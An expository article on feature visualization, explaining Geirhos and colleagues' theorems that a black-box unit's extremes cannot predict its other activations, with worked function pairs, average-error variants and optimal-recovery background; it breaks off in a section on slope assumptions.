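# Theoretical limits on what activation maximization can reveal about a black-box unit

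## Activation maximization and the claim under test

Activation maximization is a technique for finding out what a part of an artificial neural network does by searching for the input that drives that part to its highest output. When the network takes images, the search produces an image, usually called a feature visualization, which researchers commonly read as a picture of what the part detects. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method. It resembles older work on living brains. Hubel and Wiesel reported in 1959 that a neuron in a cat's visual cortex fired strongly for a bar of light, but only in certain positions and orientations. Experimenters have to try one stimulus after another on an animal, but with an artificial network they can use calculus to find how to change the input to increase the output.

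Activation maximization produces an image that shows where a unit's response is highest. Most people who use the method want to know how the unit responds in general, and it is not obvious how much they can infer about that from the image.

### A unit as a function

A network computes a great many intermediate numbers on the way from an image to its output. A unit is any one of these numbers: the output of a single neuron, say, or the average over a channel, which is one filter applied at every position in the image. Once training is over and the weights are fixed, the number depends on the input alone. So a unit is a function $f$ from images to numbers, and $f(x)$ is its activation on the image $x$. Activation maximization is the problem

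$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} f(x),$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of allowed inputs.

In the first layer of a network, a unit's activation is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Without a limit on the input, no maximum exists, because doubling every pixel value of a good pattern doubles the weighted sum. Erhan and colleagues therefore searched only among inputs of a fixed length, $\|x\| = \rho$, with $\rho$ set to the average length of the images in their dataset. Under that limit, the input that maximizes a first-layer unit is proportional to the unit's weights, which researchers were already displaying as small pictures. Deeper units have no weights that correspond directly to pixels, so the maximizing input could be displayed instead. The allowed inputs did not have to be possible images, and the results got worse when the team forced pixel values into the valid range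 for handwritten digits.

Nobody can check every image, so the search proceeds by gradient ascent. It starts from random noise, computes how the activation would change with each pixel, and moves the image a small step in the direction of increase:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The computation resembles network training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The search stops after a set number of steps or when the activation has nearly stopped rising. A search over raw pixels tends to end in high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but that people can't interpret. Practitioners therefore add a regularizer, a penalty $\lambda R(x)$ on unnatural images, which turns the problem into a search for the mode of a probability distribution.

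The result also depends on the choice of $f$. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) point out in *Feature Visualization* that the easiest way to raise a classifier's probability for a class is often to make the other classes unlikely, so an image that maximizes the probability of "dog" need not look much like a dog. They got better images by maximizing the raw class score, which the network computes before converting scores to probabilities, though they note that this may be because the probability is harder to optimize.

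### Four different inputs

A hypothetical unit responds to dog faces and, more weakly, to the fronts of cars. Its activation can reach 10 on dog faces and 6 on car fronts, and it stays close to 0 on nearly everything else. Real units are sometimes like this. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, Olah and colleagues found a unit whose optimized images show cats, foxes and cars.

The *true maximizer* is the input at which $f$ equals 10. If $f$ is continuous and its set of inputs is closed and bounded, the true maximizer exists even if nobody finds it. It may not look like a dog to a human.

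The *optimizer's image* is the image gradient ascent has produced when it stops. One run might end with a mass of snouts and eyes that has an activation of 9. Another run, starting from different noise, might stop at a radiator grille with an activation of 6, because every small change to that image lowers the activation.

The *highest-scoring dataset image* is the image in a finite collection that activates the unit most, perhaps a photograph of a terrier with an activation of 7. In a collection of street scenes without dogs, it would be a photograph of a car, and a researcher who looked only at that collection would miss the unit's response to dog faces.

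A *typical input* is an image of the kind the network mostly receives, such as a photograph of a kitchen or a beach with no dog or car in it. The unit's activation on such an image is about 0.1.

The only ordering among the four that holds by definition is that no allowed input scores above the true maximizer. The optimizer's image could in principle score below the best photograph, but in practice it tends to score far above it. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) report in *Don't trust your eyes* that feature visualizations usually produce substantially larger activations than natural images do.

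The two images that a researcher can actually obtain, the top-scoring dataset sample and the optimized image, each have a defect. Erhan and colleagues began with the top-scoring samples and gave them up for reasons that still apply. A researcher must decide how many samples to keep and how to combine them, and it is hard to tell by inspection which part of an image caused the activation. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between the two methods as a recurring trade-off. Searching a dataset can only return images it contains, which may activate the unit weakly, while optimization activates the unit strongly but can produce images unlike any photograph.

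Neither image is a typical input, which is easy to forget when looking at one. *SALVE* (2025), a method for editing the internal features of a network, uses activation maximization in the ordinary way and describes the result as "revealing the visual pattern it has learned to detect", where "it" is the feature. The optimization produces an input with a high activation. This alone does not establish that the input shows the pattern the feature detects across everything else the network will receive.

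### What users have claimed

Erhan and colleagues first claimed only that a pattern maximally exciting a unit "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". They grew more confident after experiments on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images, where searches from different starting points mostly found the same pattern. They concluded that displaying this pattern characterizes the unit well. But they also reported that this did not hold on somewhat larger patches, and they doubted that higher-layer units would still have a simple representation as images grew.

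Olah and colleagues recommended optimization for finding out "what a model is really looking for" because, they argued, it separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely accompany them. If a photograph of a terrier also contains grass and a collar, the photograph alone can't show whether the unit responds to those. Optimization starts from noise and adds only what increases the activation, apart from whatever the regularizer contributes.

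This is a good argument, but it runs in one direction. What is in the image got there because it raised $f$. It does not follow that everything which raises $f$ got into the image, and with the invented unit the car fronts did not. There is experimental reason for caution about the causal claim too: Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, concluded from a study with human participants that the method conveys causal understanding less well than people had thought. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is the standard older design for image classifiers.)

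Olah and his co-authors wrote in their conclusion, "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they presented the technique as a building block to combine with other tools. They also noted that a dataset lets the researcher look at images across the whole range of activations, while optimization generally yields one extremely positive example and, with some effort, a very negative one.

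Researchers still use the method and still give its results the stronger reading. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied it to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. For the class units of all four networks, they obtained recognizable features of ladybirds, monarch butterflies and pineapples. They inferred from these images that such units capture the global structure of a class "rather than merely local texture patterns". This is a claim about how the units work in general, based on images that drive them to the top of their range. Other studies apply the technique to new kinds of unit instead of single neurons. SALVE applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder. This auxiliary network re-expresses a layer's activity as a larger set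 of features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each represents a single concept. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximizes the summed activation of several neurons that contribute to a decision, and takes the resulting image to represent the features those neurons encode.

### Prediction as the test

Whether such inferences hold depends on what one may assume about $f$. Writers on this subject often call the network a "black box", although anyone who runs gradient ascent on it has access to its internals, since the method needs gradients. Here, a unit is a black box in the sense that the user assumes nothing about the function it computes. The user does not know, for instance, that $f$ changes slowly between similar images or that it has a single peak. Geirhos and colleagues observe that the literature on feature visualization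 places no such conditions on $f$, and their analysis places none either.

They also propose a way to make "understanding" precise. If a picture helps someone understand a unit, it should help that person predict $f(x)$ on new inputs. Anyone with the weights can compute $f(x)$ by running the network, without understanding the unit. A picture or description is supposed to tell a person something without the network at hand, so the fair test is what the person can predict from it alone.

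Geirhos and colleagues consider three levels of prediction. The user might predict the activation $f(x)$ exactly, predict it to within some error $\varepsilon$, or say only whether it is closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum. Suppose someone has seen the mass of snouts from the invented unit, knows that its activations run from 0 to 10, and has to judge a photograph of a van that scores 6. Going by the snouts, they would predict a value near 0. That prediction fails at all three levels for any reasonable $\varepsilon$, including the easiest, since 6 is closer to 10 than to 0. One mixed unit is weak evidence about units in general, but Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for a black-box unit, knowing the location and height of the extremes cannot guarantee success even at the easiest level.

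Olah and colleagues, like critics of activation maximization, judge an interpretation of a unit by what it predicts. One of their optimized images, for a unit in the middle of GoogLeNet, shows eyes and downward-curving edges, and a viewer might infer that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimized several images at once, adding a term that makes the images differ from one another. Some of these had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, so they revised the interpretation to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this. One that activated the unit showed a spoon whose texture and colour happened to resemble dog fur, which the dog-head interpretation would not have predicted.

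Experiments with people have the same form. According to Geirhos and colleagues, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants the maximally and minimally activating visualizations of a unit, then asked which of two photographs strongly activated it. Participants did better than chance, but the task was easier than predicting activations for arbitrary inputs. The experimenters had chosen one photograph with an extremely high activation and one with an extremely low activation, which excluded intermediate cases such as a van with an activation of 6. Participants also did better when they saw highly activating photographs instead of synthetic images.

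Language models can now take the participants' place. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a model writes a one-sentence account of what excites a unit, such as "green vegetation" with some detail about leaves and grass. A model acting as simulator then receives this sentence with captions of new image patches and estimates the unit's activation on each patch from 0 to 10. The scale includes moderate values, so an account that fits only the strongest responses can score lower. But the simulator works from captions, so a poor score may also result from a caption that omits the detail the unit responds to.

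All of these tests need new inputs, and the result depends on which inputs are chosen. An account might predict well on photographs and fail on television static. Someone who cares only about photographs can reasonably ignore that failure, since static is very unlikely under the natural distribution, the one from which the inputs of interest come. A guarantee over every possible input is a much stronger requirement.

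### Pictures as sources of hypotheses

Many practitioners would say that a visualization should not be judged by how well it predicts a unit's behaviour, because it only suggests what the unit might do and other evidence has to settle whether it does. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) also separates suggestion from confirmation, but uses highly activating dataset images instead of visualizations. It selects images on which a neuron is consistently active, generates candidate concepts from them, and then verifies the candidates. Geirhos and colleagues criticize feature visualization but take a similar position, recommending it for exploration and advising against it for confirmation.

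Activation maximization is useful for raising suspicions about what a unit has learned. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept such as "horse" from a network's internal activity. They trained deliberately wrong probes, using as positive examples only images that lacked the concept but that a first probe had misclassified as containing it. These probes still classified the concept correctly 74 per cent of the time on average, compared with 81 per cent for ordinary probes. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found the concept rather than something that tends to appear beside it. The team used visualizations to see what the probes had picked up.

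Taken as a source of hypotheses, a picture cannot be refuted by the van, but it can still be a poor source. "This unit detects dog faces" has content only if it implies something about activations on untried images, so verifying it still requires predicting $f(x)$. The picture also influences which images the verifier thinks to try. A researcher who has seen only snouts will test photographs of dogs and find high activations, test photographs of furniture and find low ones, and record a verified dog detector. The researcher will discover the response to cars only if something other than the maximizer supplies images of them. A longer list of top-scoring images might do so. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the several concepts to which one unit responds, starts from such a list and notes that a longer one covers a broader range of activation strengths and may catch more concepts. For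 the invented unit, the list would have to extend past the dogs to images with an activation of 6.

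## Why two units with the same extremes can differ everywhere else

Suppose a second unit responds to dog faces exactly as the first one does but stays at 0 on cars. Both units reach 10 on the same dog image and fall to 0 on the same blank wall. A person who has only those two images and their values has the same information about both units, and so makes the same prediction for the photograph of the van. The first unit responds to the van with 6 and the second with 0, so the prediction is wrong for at least one of them.

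Geirhos and colleagues turned this observation into theorems. Wieland Brendel had the idea that a maximizer constrains a function too little, and Blair Bilodeau formalized it and proved the results. The proofs use little more than the triangle inequality, and readers can follow them by considering a function of one variable.

### What the user receives and what the user must predict

An input is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, so the set of inputs is $\mathcal{I} = [0,1]^d$. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side has $d = 150{,}528$. Activations also lie between 0 and 1, as class probabilities do, and as the activations of any bounded unit do after rescaling. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all functions from $\mathcal{I}$ to $[0,1]$. The user receives the extremes of one such function:

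$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f_{\min},\; f_{\max}).$$

Suppose we know a unit's minimizer, its maximizer, and its activation at each. (The theory excludes wildly discontinuous functions, which may have no maximum.) This is often more than we have in practice, because gradient ascent may stop short of the true maximizer, and a published visualization often comes without a minimizer or any numbers. If we can't predict the unit's other activations even from its true extremes, a better optimizer won't help.

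A decoder $D$ is any rule that turns the four items into a prediction $g = D(\Phi(f))$ for every input. It could be a formula, a language model, or a person experienced at reading such images, as long as the same four items always lead to the same prediction. The theorems don't cover someone who also consults the training data, because that information is outside $\Phi(f)$.

Geirhos and colleagues measure error at the worst input:

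$$\|f - g\|_\infty = \sup_{x \in \mathcal{I}} |f(x) - g(x)|.$$

Exact prediction requires an error of 0, and approximate prediction requires an error of at most $\varepsilon$. The easiest grade only requires the decoder to place each input's activation on the correct side of the midpoint of the unit's range, $m = (f_{\min} + f_{\max})/2$.

### Guessing the midpoint

Some guarantee is always available. Every activation lies between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, so no activation is further than half the range from the midpoint. A decoder that predicts $m$ for every input therefore satisfies

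$$\|f - D(\Phi(f))\|_\infty \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

This is Proposition 1 of the paper. For a unit that runs from 0 to 10, the user predicts 5 for every photograph and is never off by more than 5. This decoder uses the two extreme values and ignores both images. If the images help in this framework, some decoder that uses them should guarantee a smaller maximum error.

### One prediction for two functions

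Suppose that $f_1$ and $f_2$ have the same extremes. Any decoder must return the same prediction $g$ for both. At each input $x$, the triangle inequality gives

$$|f_1(x) - f_2(x)| \le |f_1(x) - g(x)| + |g(x) - f_2(x)|.$$

If two numbers add up to at least some total, the larger one is at least half of it. So at the input where $f_1$ and $f_2$ differ most, $g$ misses one of them by at least half their difference:

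$$\max_{f \in \{f_1, f_2\}} \|f - D(\Phi(f))\|_\infty \ge \frac{\|f_1 - f_2\|_\infty}{2}.$$

This is Lemma 3, and the rest of the argument depends on it. To show that no decoder can do well on a class of functions, it is enough to find two functions in the class that have the same extremes but lie far apart. The derivation holds for any decoder $D$, however sophisticated it is or however much computing power it has. Randomizing the decoder doesn't help either, at least with the size of the error, because the inequality holds for every outcome of the coin flips and therefore for the expected errors.

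### The pair that disagrees at 0.5

Suppose a unit's input is a single number, its minimizer is 0.2, its maximizer is 0.8, and its activations range from 0 to 1. Geirhos and colleagues' construction then gives two functions that both start at 0 and end at 1. The first, $f_1$, stays at 0 until 0.5 and climbs to 1 at 0.8, while $f_2$ starts to climb at 0.2 and reaches 1 at 0.5.

| $x$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 1 |
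|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1(x)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $f_2(x)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at 0.2 and a maximum of 1 at 0.8. At 0.5 they differ by 1, which is the entire range. By Lemma 3, every decoder has an error of at least 0.5 on one of them, so none can improve on the worst-case error of 0.5 from always outputting the midpoint.

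The same construction works for any extremes. One puts the changeover halfway between the minimizer and the maximizer, stretches the heights to run from $f_{\min}$ to $f_{\max}$, and mirrors the picture if the maximizer lies to the left. With many pixels, one can choose a pixel at which the two extreme images differ and let both functions depend on that pixel alone. The result is Theorem 1. For every decoder $D$ and every function $f$ in the class, there is a function $f'$ in the same class with $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$ and

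$$\|f' - D(\Phi(f'))\|_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

Knowing the two images therefore doesn't improve on the guarantee from the two values alone. No error bound $\varepsilon$ smaller than half the range is achievable, so exact prediction is impossible unless the unit is constant.

Theorem 2 covers the easiest grade and can be proved using the same pair. At 0.5, $f_1$ is at its minimum and $f_2$ is at its maximum, so any answer the decoder gives there is wrong for one of them. A coin flip does help here, since it is right half the time for either function, but that is no better than answering without the images.

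### How ordinary the pair is

The pair of functions belongs to several restricted classes at once. Geirhos and colleagues chose it to address the possible objection that the result depends on strange functions that no network would compute.

Both functions are *piecewise affine* (made of straight segments) and *monotone* (never decreasing as $x$ increases). A user who knows in advance that the unit has both properties still cannot tell $f_1$ from $f_2$.

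Small neural networks compute both. A ReLU neuron outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Two such neurons are enough for each function:

$$f_1(x) = \tfrac{10}{3}\left[\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.8)\right],$$
$$f_2(x) = \tfrac{10}{3}\left[\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)\right].$$

For other extremes the paper relies on a known result that a sufficiently large network can represent any piecewise affine function exactly.

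Each function is also the best possible outcome of training on some data. Training usually relies on empirical risk minimization, which picks the function with the smallest average loss. Suppose $x$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and labeled 1 with probability $f_1(x)$ and 0 otherwise. At 0.65 half the labels are 1, and below 0.5 none are. Under squared error, the best prediction at each $x$ is the average label there, which is $f_1(x)$. If the labels are generated from $f_2$ instead, $f_2$ is best. Geirhos and colleagues show this for all Bregman losses, which include squared error.

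This last step depends on the user not knowing the training data. Near 0.5, almost every label is 0 in the first dataset and 1 in the second, so a user who had seen the data would know which function to expect. In the theorem, the user knows only that the unit is optimal for *some* dataset, which rules out neither function because a suitable dataset exists for each. The argument also concerns only the minimum of the expected loss, and does not establish whether training on realistic data tends to produce such functions.

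### For every function there is another

The order of "for every" and "there exists" in Theorem 1 is easy to get wrong. Geirhos and colleagues discuss three claims of different strength.

The weakest claim would be that feature visualization fails for at least one function. This would be of little interest, because one pathological unit would prove it. The strongest claim would be that it fails for every function, but this is trivially false. For any $f$, there is a decoder that, by luck or otherwise, responds to $\Phi(f)$ by returning $f$ itself, and so predicts $f$ perfectly. A continuous function also takes every value between its minimum and maximum, so even a constant guess in that range is exactly right for some input. For example, the constant 0.5 is right about $f_1$ at 0.65.

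A decoder may succeed on the user's unit, but the theorem shows that some other unit in the class has the same extremes and makes that decoder fail. The other unit can depend on the decoder. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that any particular reading of a visualization is wrong. A user who looks at the snouts and predicts a dog detector may be entirely right. But the user can't cite the snouts, the blank wall, or the two activations as the reason for confidence, because all of these would be the same if the prediction were badly wrong.

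The participants in Borowski's experiment who beat chance did so because their way of reading the images suited the units they saw, so they are not a counterexample. Geirhos and colleagues go further and describe a kind of "no free lunch", in which an observer who is well above chance on one function must be well below chance on another. Theorem 2 doesn't imply this, since a single misjudged input is enough to satisfy it, but a short argument proves it for unrestricted functions. Suppose we keep the two extremes fixed and reflect every other activation in the midpoint, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1 and 0.3 becomes 0.7. This moves almost every input to the other side of the midpoint. Leaving aside inputs exactly at the midpoint, a decoder that sorted 80 per cent of inputs correctly for the old function sorts 20 per cent correctly for the new one. The reflected function jumps near its extremes, so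 the argument for continuous functions requires adjusting it, but only in two very small neighbourhoods.

### Functions with a single minimizer and a single maximizer

The claim that both functions have the same extremes assumes that $\Phi$ happens to return 0.2 and 0.8 for each, although neither function has a unique minimizer or maximizer. Because $f_1$ is flat up to 0.5, every point from 0 to 0.5 is a minimizer, and every point from 0.8 to 1 is a maximizer. For $f_2$, the minimizers run from 0 to 0.2 and the maximizers from 0.5 to 1. If $\Phi$ instead returned the leftmost maximizer, it would give 0.8 for $f_1$ and 0.5 for $f_2$, and the user could tell them apart.

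A slight slope on the flat pieces removes the problem. Choose a small number $\delta$ and join the following points with straight lines:

| $x$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tilted $f_1$ | $\delta$ | 0 | $\delta$ | 1 | $1-\delta$ |
| tilted $f_2$ | $\delta$ | 0 | $1-\delta$ | 1 | $1-\delta$ |

Both functions now have 0.2 as their only minimizer and 0.8 as their only maximizer, so no tie-breaking rule can distinguish them. At 0.5 they differ by $1 - 2\delta$, and Lemma 3 gives an error of at least $0.5 - \delta$ on one of them, which is 0.49 when $\delta = 0.01$. The bound drops by only $\delta$, which can be arbitrarily small. The functions are still piecewise affine, a small ReLU network can still represent them, and they are still optimal for some data. Their values at 0.5 are also still on opposite sides of the midpoint, so the easiest grade of prediction fails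 as before.

The tilted functions aren't monotone, since they fall before 0.2 and again after 0.8. No slope could avoid this, because a function that never decreases is at least as low at 0 as at 0.2, so 0.2 can't be its only minimizer. If a monotone function has a unique minimizer and maximizer, they must be at the two ends of the interval. The repair works for such functions too. One function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to $\delta$ at 0.5 and then to 1 at $x = 1$, while the other rises from 0 to $1 - \delta$ at 0.5 and then to 1. Both increase everywhere, and they still differ by $1 - 2\delta$ at 0.5.

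### Average error instead of worst-case error

A more serious complaint is that the theorems measure error at the worst input. A decoder that is nearly right on every photograph except one, where it is badly wrong, would count as a failure, even though most users would be happy with it.

Geirhos and colleagues describe the choice to measure the largest error as mainly one of convenience. They argue that the $L_p$ norms, which average the $p$-th power of the error over all inputs, are equivalent on bounded, finite-dimensional spaces, so the same results would hold with different constants. This equivalence holds for lists of numbers of fixed length, because the largest absolute value in a list of $n$ numbers is at most $n$ times the average. Functions on $[0,1]^d$ aren't such lists, even though each of their inputs is. A triangular spike with height 1 and base $w$ has a largest value of 1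 and an average of $w/2$, which approaches zero as the spike narrows, so no fixed multiple of the average can bound the largest value. Digital images are finite in number, so a function on them is a finite list and a constant does exist. But that constant is the number of possible images, which makes the resulting lower bound on the average error practically zero.

The difference matters for $f_1$ and $f_2$. The gap between them is a triangle of height 1 between 0.2 and 0.8, so they differ by only 0.3 on average. Lemma 3 also holds for average error, because average error satisfies the triangle inequality, but it now guarantees only that a decoder's average error is at least 0.15 on one of them. A decoder that predicts the average of the two functions has an average error of 0.15 on both.

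A different pair restores the conclusion for unrestricted functions. Let $P$ be 0 everywhere except for a narrow triangular peak that reaches 1 at the maximizer, 0.8. Let $Q$ be 1 everywhere except for a narrow triangular dip that reaches 0 at the minimizer, 0.2. Give the peak and the dip a base of 0.02 each. Outside those two slivers, $Q - P = 1$. Each triangle takes away an area of 0.01, so

$$\int_0^1 |Q(x) - P(x)|\,dx = 1 - 0.01 - 0.01 = 0.98.$$

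Any decoder therefore has an average error of at least 0.49 on at least one of $P$ and $Q$, and narrower triangles bring this bound arbitrarily close to 0.5. The first unit is off for nearly every input and the second is on for nearly every input, yet their extremes agree. Ties arise here too, and the same repair works. If we raise the floor of $P$ to 0.01 with a tiny dip to 0 at 0.2, and lower the ceiling of $Q$ to 0.99 with a tiny peak to 1 at 0.8, the guaranteed average error is still 0.48.

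The conclusion holds on average for unrestricted functions, piecewise affine functions and ReLU networks, since $P$ and $Q$ consist of a few straight segments. It doesn't hold at full strength for monotone functions. If such a function is 0 at 0.2 and 1 at 0.8, it must be 0 to the left of 0.2 and 1 to the right of 0.8. A decoder that fills in those values and guesses 0.5 in between has an average error of at most 0.3.

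Theorem 2 also needs care, because its published statement and proof measure wrong answers differently. The statement uses a 2-norm, under which the bound of 1 would mean that the decoder puts almost every input on the wrong side of the midpoint. This is false for monotone functions, because the decoder just described is right on at least 40 per cent of inputs. The proof uses the worst input, and the theorem is correct under that measure. For unrestricted functions, the 2-norm version is also true. Given any prediction $g$, one can define a function that equals 0.01 wherever $g$ is above 0.5 and 0.99 everywhere else, and then set its values at the minimizer and maximizer to 0 and 1. The decoder is wrong about which side of the midpoint this function is on at every input but those two.

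In an image space with many dimensions, the peak of $P$ can be wide along every dimension and still fill almost none of the space. Suppose it extends a quarter of the brightness range in both directions for each of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph. It then occupies at most $(1/2)^{150{,}528}$ of the space. That fraction counts all possible pixel arrays equally, and almost all of them look like static. For another distribution, such as that of photographs, what matters is the probability of landing in the peak or the dip. As long as the distribution gives each of the two extreme images zero probability, making the peak and dip narrow enough makes this probability negligible, and the average error on $P$ or $Q$ is again close to half the range.

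### Natural images and longer lists

Restricting the inputs to photographs, which excludes static, helps less than users might hope, because Lemma 3 doesn't depend on the shape of the input set. Suppose that, among photographs, the blank wall is the minimizer and a terrier is the maximizer. The van is a third photograph, and an unrestricted function can take any value on it between the two extremes. Continuity doesn't rule this out, because the van is some distance from both other images, and a peak around the terrier can be narrow enough to exclude it.

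The problem is worse when the user searches over all inputs but makes predictions only about photographs. The optimized image usually looks unlike any photograph. If both extreme images lie at some distance from every photograph, $P$'s whole peak and $Q$'s whole dip can lie in regions that contain no photographs. $P$ is then at its minimum on every photograph and $Q$ is at its maximum, even though both units have the same visualization.

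Geirhos and colleagues argue that their results extend to the common practice of showing several images instead of one, as long as the method doesn't narrow down the set of possible functions too much. They point out that two simple functions can share five or ten local maxima and behave very differently even close to them. For example, one function could have narrow spikes at ten points, and the other could have broad hills of the same heights at those points.

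A ranked list also limits how high the unlisted photographs can score. Suppose that a researcher scores a collection of photographs on the invented unit and shows the user the nine best, with activations from 10 down to 9. The unlisted photographs can still score anywhere from 0 to 9, so the best guaranteed error for them falls only from 5 to 4.5. The van's activation could still be the value that either of the two units at the start of this section gives it. In general, if the lowest activation on the list is $v$, no decoder can guarantee an error below $(v - f_{\min})/2$ for the unlisted photographs. The improvement is slight as long as the list stays near the top. Once the list reaches down to the midpoint, at 5, the easiest grade of prediction becomes possible, because every unlisted photograph must be nearer to the minimum than to the maximum. But the researcher must then show every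 photograph in the collection that scores above 5, and the limit applies only to that collection, so a new photograph of a van could still score anywhere from 0 to 10.

### The radius of information

The reasoning behind Lemma 3 is older than feature visualization. Mathematicians who study *optimal recovery* ask how well an unknown function, or a quantity that depends on it, can be reconstructed from a limited set of measurements. *S-Procedure Relaxation* (2023) describes the field as a non-statistical theory of learning, in which one judges a method by its worst case relative to a model of what is already known about the function.

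*Information and Computation*, by Traub and Woźniakowski, introduces its central idea, the *radius of information*, with an integral. Someone wants the area under a curve $f$ between 0 and 1 but can only measure its height at $n$ points. Many curves pass through the same $n$ heights. In the paper's example, the areas under all the curves consistent with the measurements and with whatever else is known about $f$ fill an interval. Since the measurements can't distinguish these curves, the true area could be anywhere in the interval, and the safest answer is its midpoint. The radius of information is the distance from the midpoint to either end. Choosing the midpoint guarantees an error no larger than this radius, and no algorithm that relies on these measurements can guarantee a smaller one.

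For a unit, the measurements are the extremes and the unknown is $f(x)$ at some new input. If nothing else is known, $f(x)$ can take any value from $f_{\min}$ to $f_{\max}$, excluding the endpoints if the extremes are unique. The radius of this set of values is half the range. Proposition 1 gives the upper bound on the error, which guessing the midpoint attains, and Theorem 1 gives the matching lower bound. Lemma 3 connects the distance between indistinguishable functions to unavoidable error. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) states the same principle for general problems, that an algorithm can't separate inputs that produce the same information, so the best it can do is return the centre of the set of possible solutions.

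The older theory also shows how strong the quantifiers in Theorem 1 are. *S-Procedure Relaxation* distinguishes the *local* worst-case error, for one fixed set of measurements, from the *global* one, which is the largest local error over all possible measurements. A large global error may come from a few unfavorable measurements that never occur in practice. Theorem 1 is a local result. For any pair of images and values the user gets, the unavoidable error is half the range between those values. In these classes, the error is therefore zero only for a constant unit, where prediction is trivial.

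Traub and Woźniakowski compare the midpoint rule with a more natural one, the interpolatory algorithm, which picks any function that fits the measurements and answers as though that function were the true one. They show that its error can be up to twice the radius. People who look at a mass of snouts and conclude that the unit detects dog faces are doing something very similar, choosing one function that fits the picture and predicting from it. If the unit is a black box, their prediction of 0 for the van could be off by as much as 10, while the uninformative guess of 5 could be off by at most 5. But their prediction may be exactly right, which the midpoint guess rarely is. Whether that chance justifies the larger possible error depends on how likely dog detectors are compared with the alternatives, and the extremes contain no information about that.

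More measurements don't help by themselves. Traub and Woźniakowski note that for any smooth $f$ and any sample points $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the function

$$g(t) = f(t) + c \prod_{i=1}^{n} (t - t_i)^2$$

has exactly the same values at all $n$ points, and by choosing $c$ one can make its integral differ from that of $f$ by any amount. Extremes are slightly better than ordinary samples in this respect, because they bound the function everywhere and so exclude very large $c$. But inside those bounds the function is just as free. Traub and Woźniakowski get a useful answer only after they restrict the class, by assuming that the slope of $f$ never exceeds 1 in size. Each measurement then limits the function in its neighbourhood as well as at a single point. With $n$ samples at the centres of $n$ equal intervals, the radius comes to $1/(4n)$, so ten samples determine the integral to within 0.025.

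## Smoothness, convexity and linearity as assumptions

Traub and Woźniakowski could bound an unknown integral once they limited the slope of the curve. Someone reading a feature visualization can likewise assume something about the unit in advance. Geirhos and colleagues work through a list of such assumptions, which runs from none to the assumption that the unit is constant. Several are too weak to exclude the functions $f_1$ and $f_2$, which are both monotone, piecewise affine and computable by a small network that is optimal for some dataset. A strict enough limit on slope excludes the pair, as does convexity or linearity.

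Write $R = f_{\max} - f_{\min}$ for the unit's range. Under each assumption, the extremes leave the following open:

| Assumption about the unit | What stays undetermined | Smallest error a decoder can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a neural network, or a network optimal for some data | Any value in the range, at almost any other input | $R/2$ |
| Piecewise affine | The number and position of rises and falls | $R/2$ |
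| Monotone | Where between the extremes the rise happens | $R/2$ |
| Lipschitz with known $L$ | Any value in the range, at inputs at least $R/L$ from both extremes | $R/2$, or less if every input is close to an extreme |
| Convex | How late the rise towards the maximizer comes | $R/2$ |
| Affine, several pixel values | How the weight divides among the pixel values on which the extremes differ | $R/2$ if they differ on two or more |
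| Affine, one pixel value | Nothing | 0 |
| Constant | Nothing | 0 |

### A known limit on slope

Suppose the user knows a number $L$, a Lipschitz constant, such that

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,\|x - y\|$$

for every two inputs. For a differentiable unit on a box of images, the smallest such $L$ is the largest size its gradient reaches anywhere in the box, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). The activation can't rise faster than $L$ per unit of distance from the minimizer, and it can't fall faster than that from the maximizer. It therefore lies between an upper and a lower envelope:

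$$u(x) = \min\{f_{\max},\; f_{\min} + L\|x - x_{\min}\|\},$$
$$\ell(x) = \max\{f_{\min},\; f_{\max} - L\|x - x_{\max}\|\}.$$

Each envelope is itself a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ and the given extremes, so the unit could be either one. By Lemma 3, no decoder can guarantee an error at $x$ smaller than half the gap $u(x) - \ell(x)$. A decoder that predicts the average of the two envelopes achieves this bound.

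The lower envelope also shows how far from the maximizer the user can still be sure of a high activation. It stays above the midpoint $m$ as long as $L\|x - x_{\max}\|$ is less than half the range, so $f(x) > m$ whenever

$$\|x - x_{\max}\| < \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2L}.$$

Within the same radius of the minimizer, the activation must lie below $m$.

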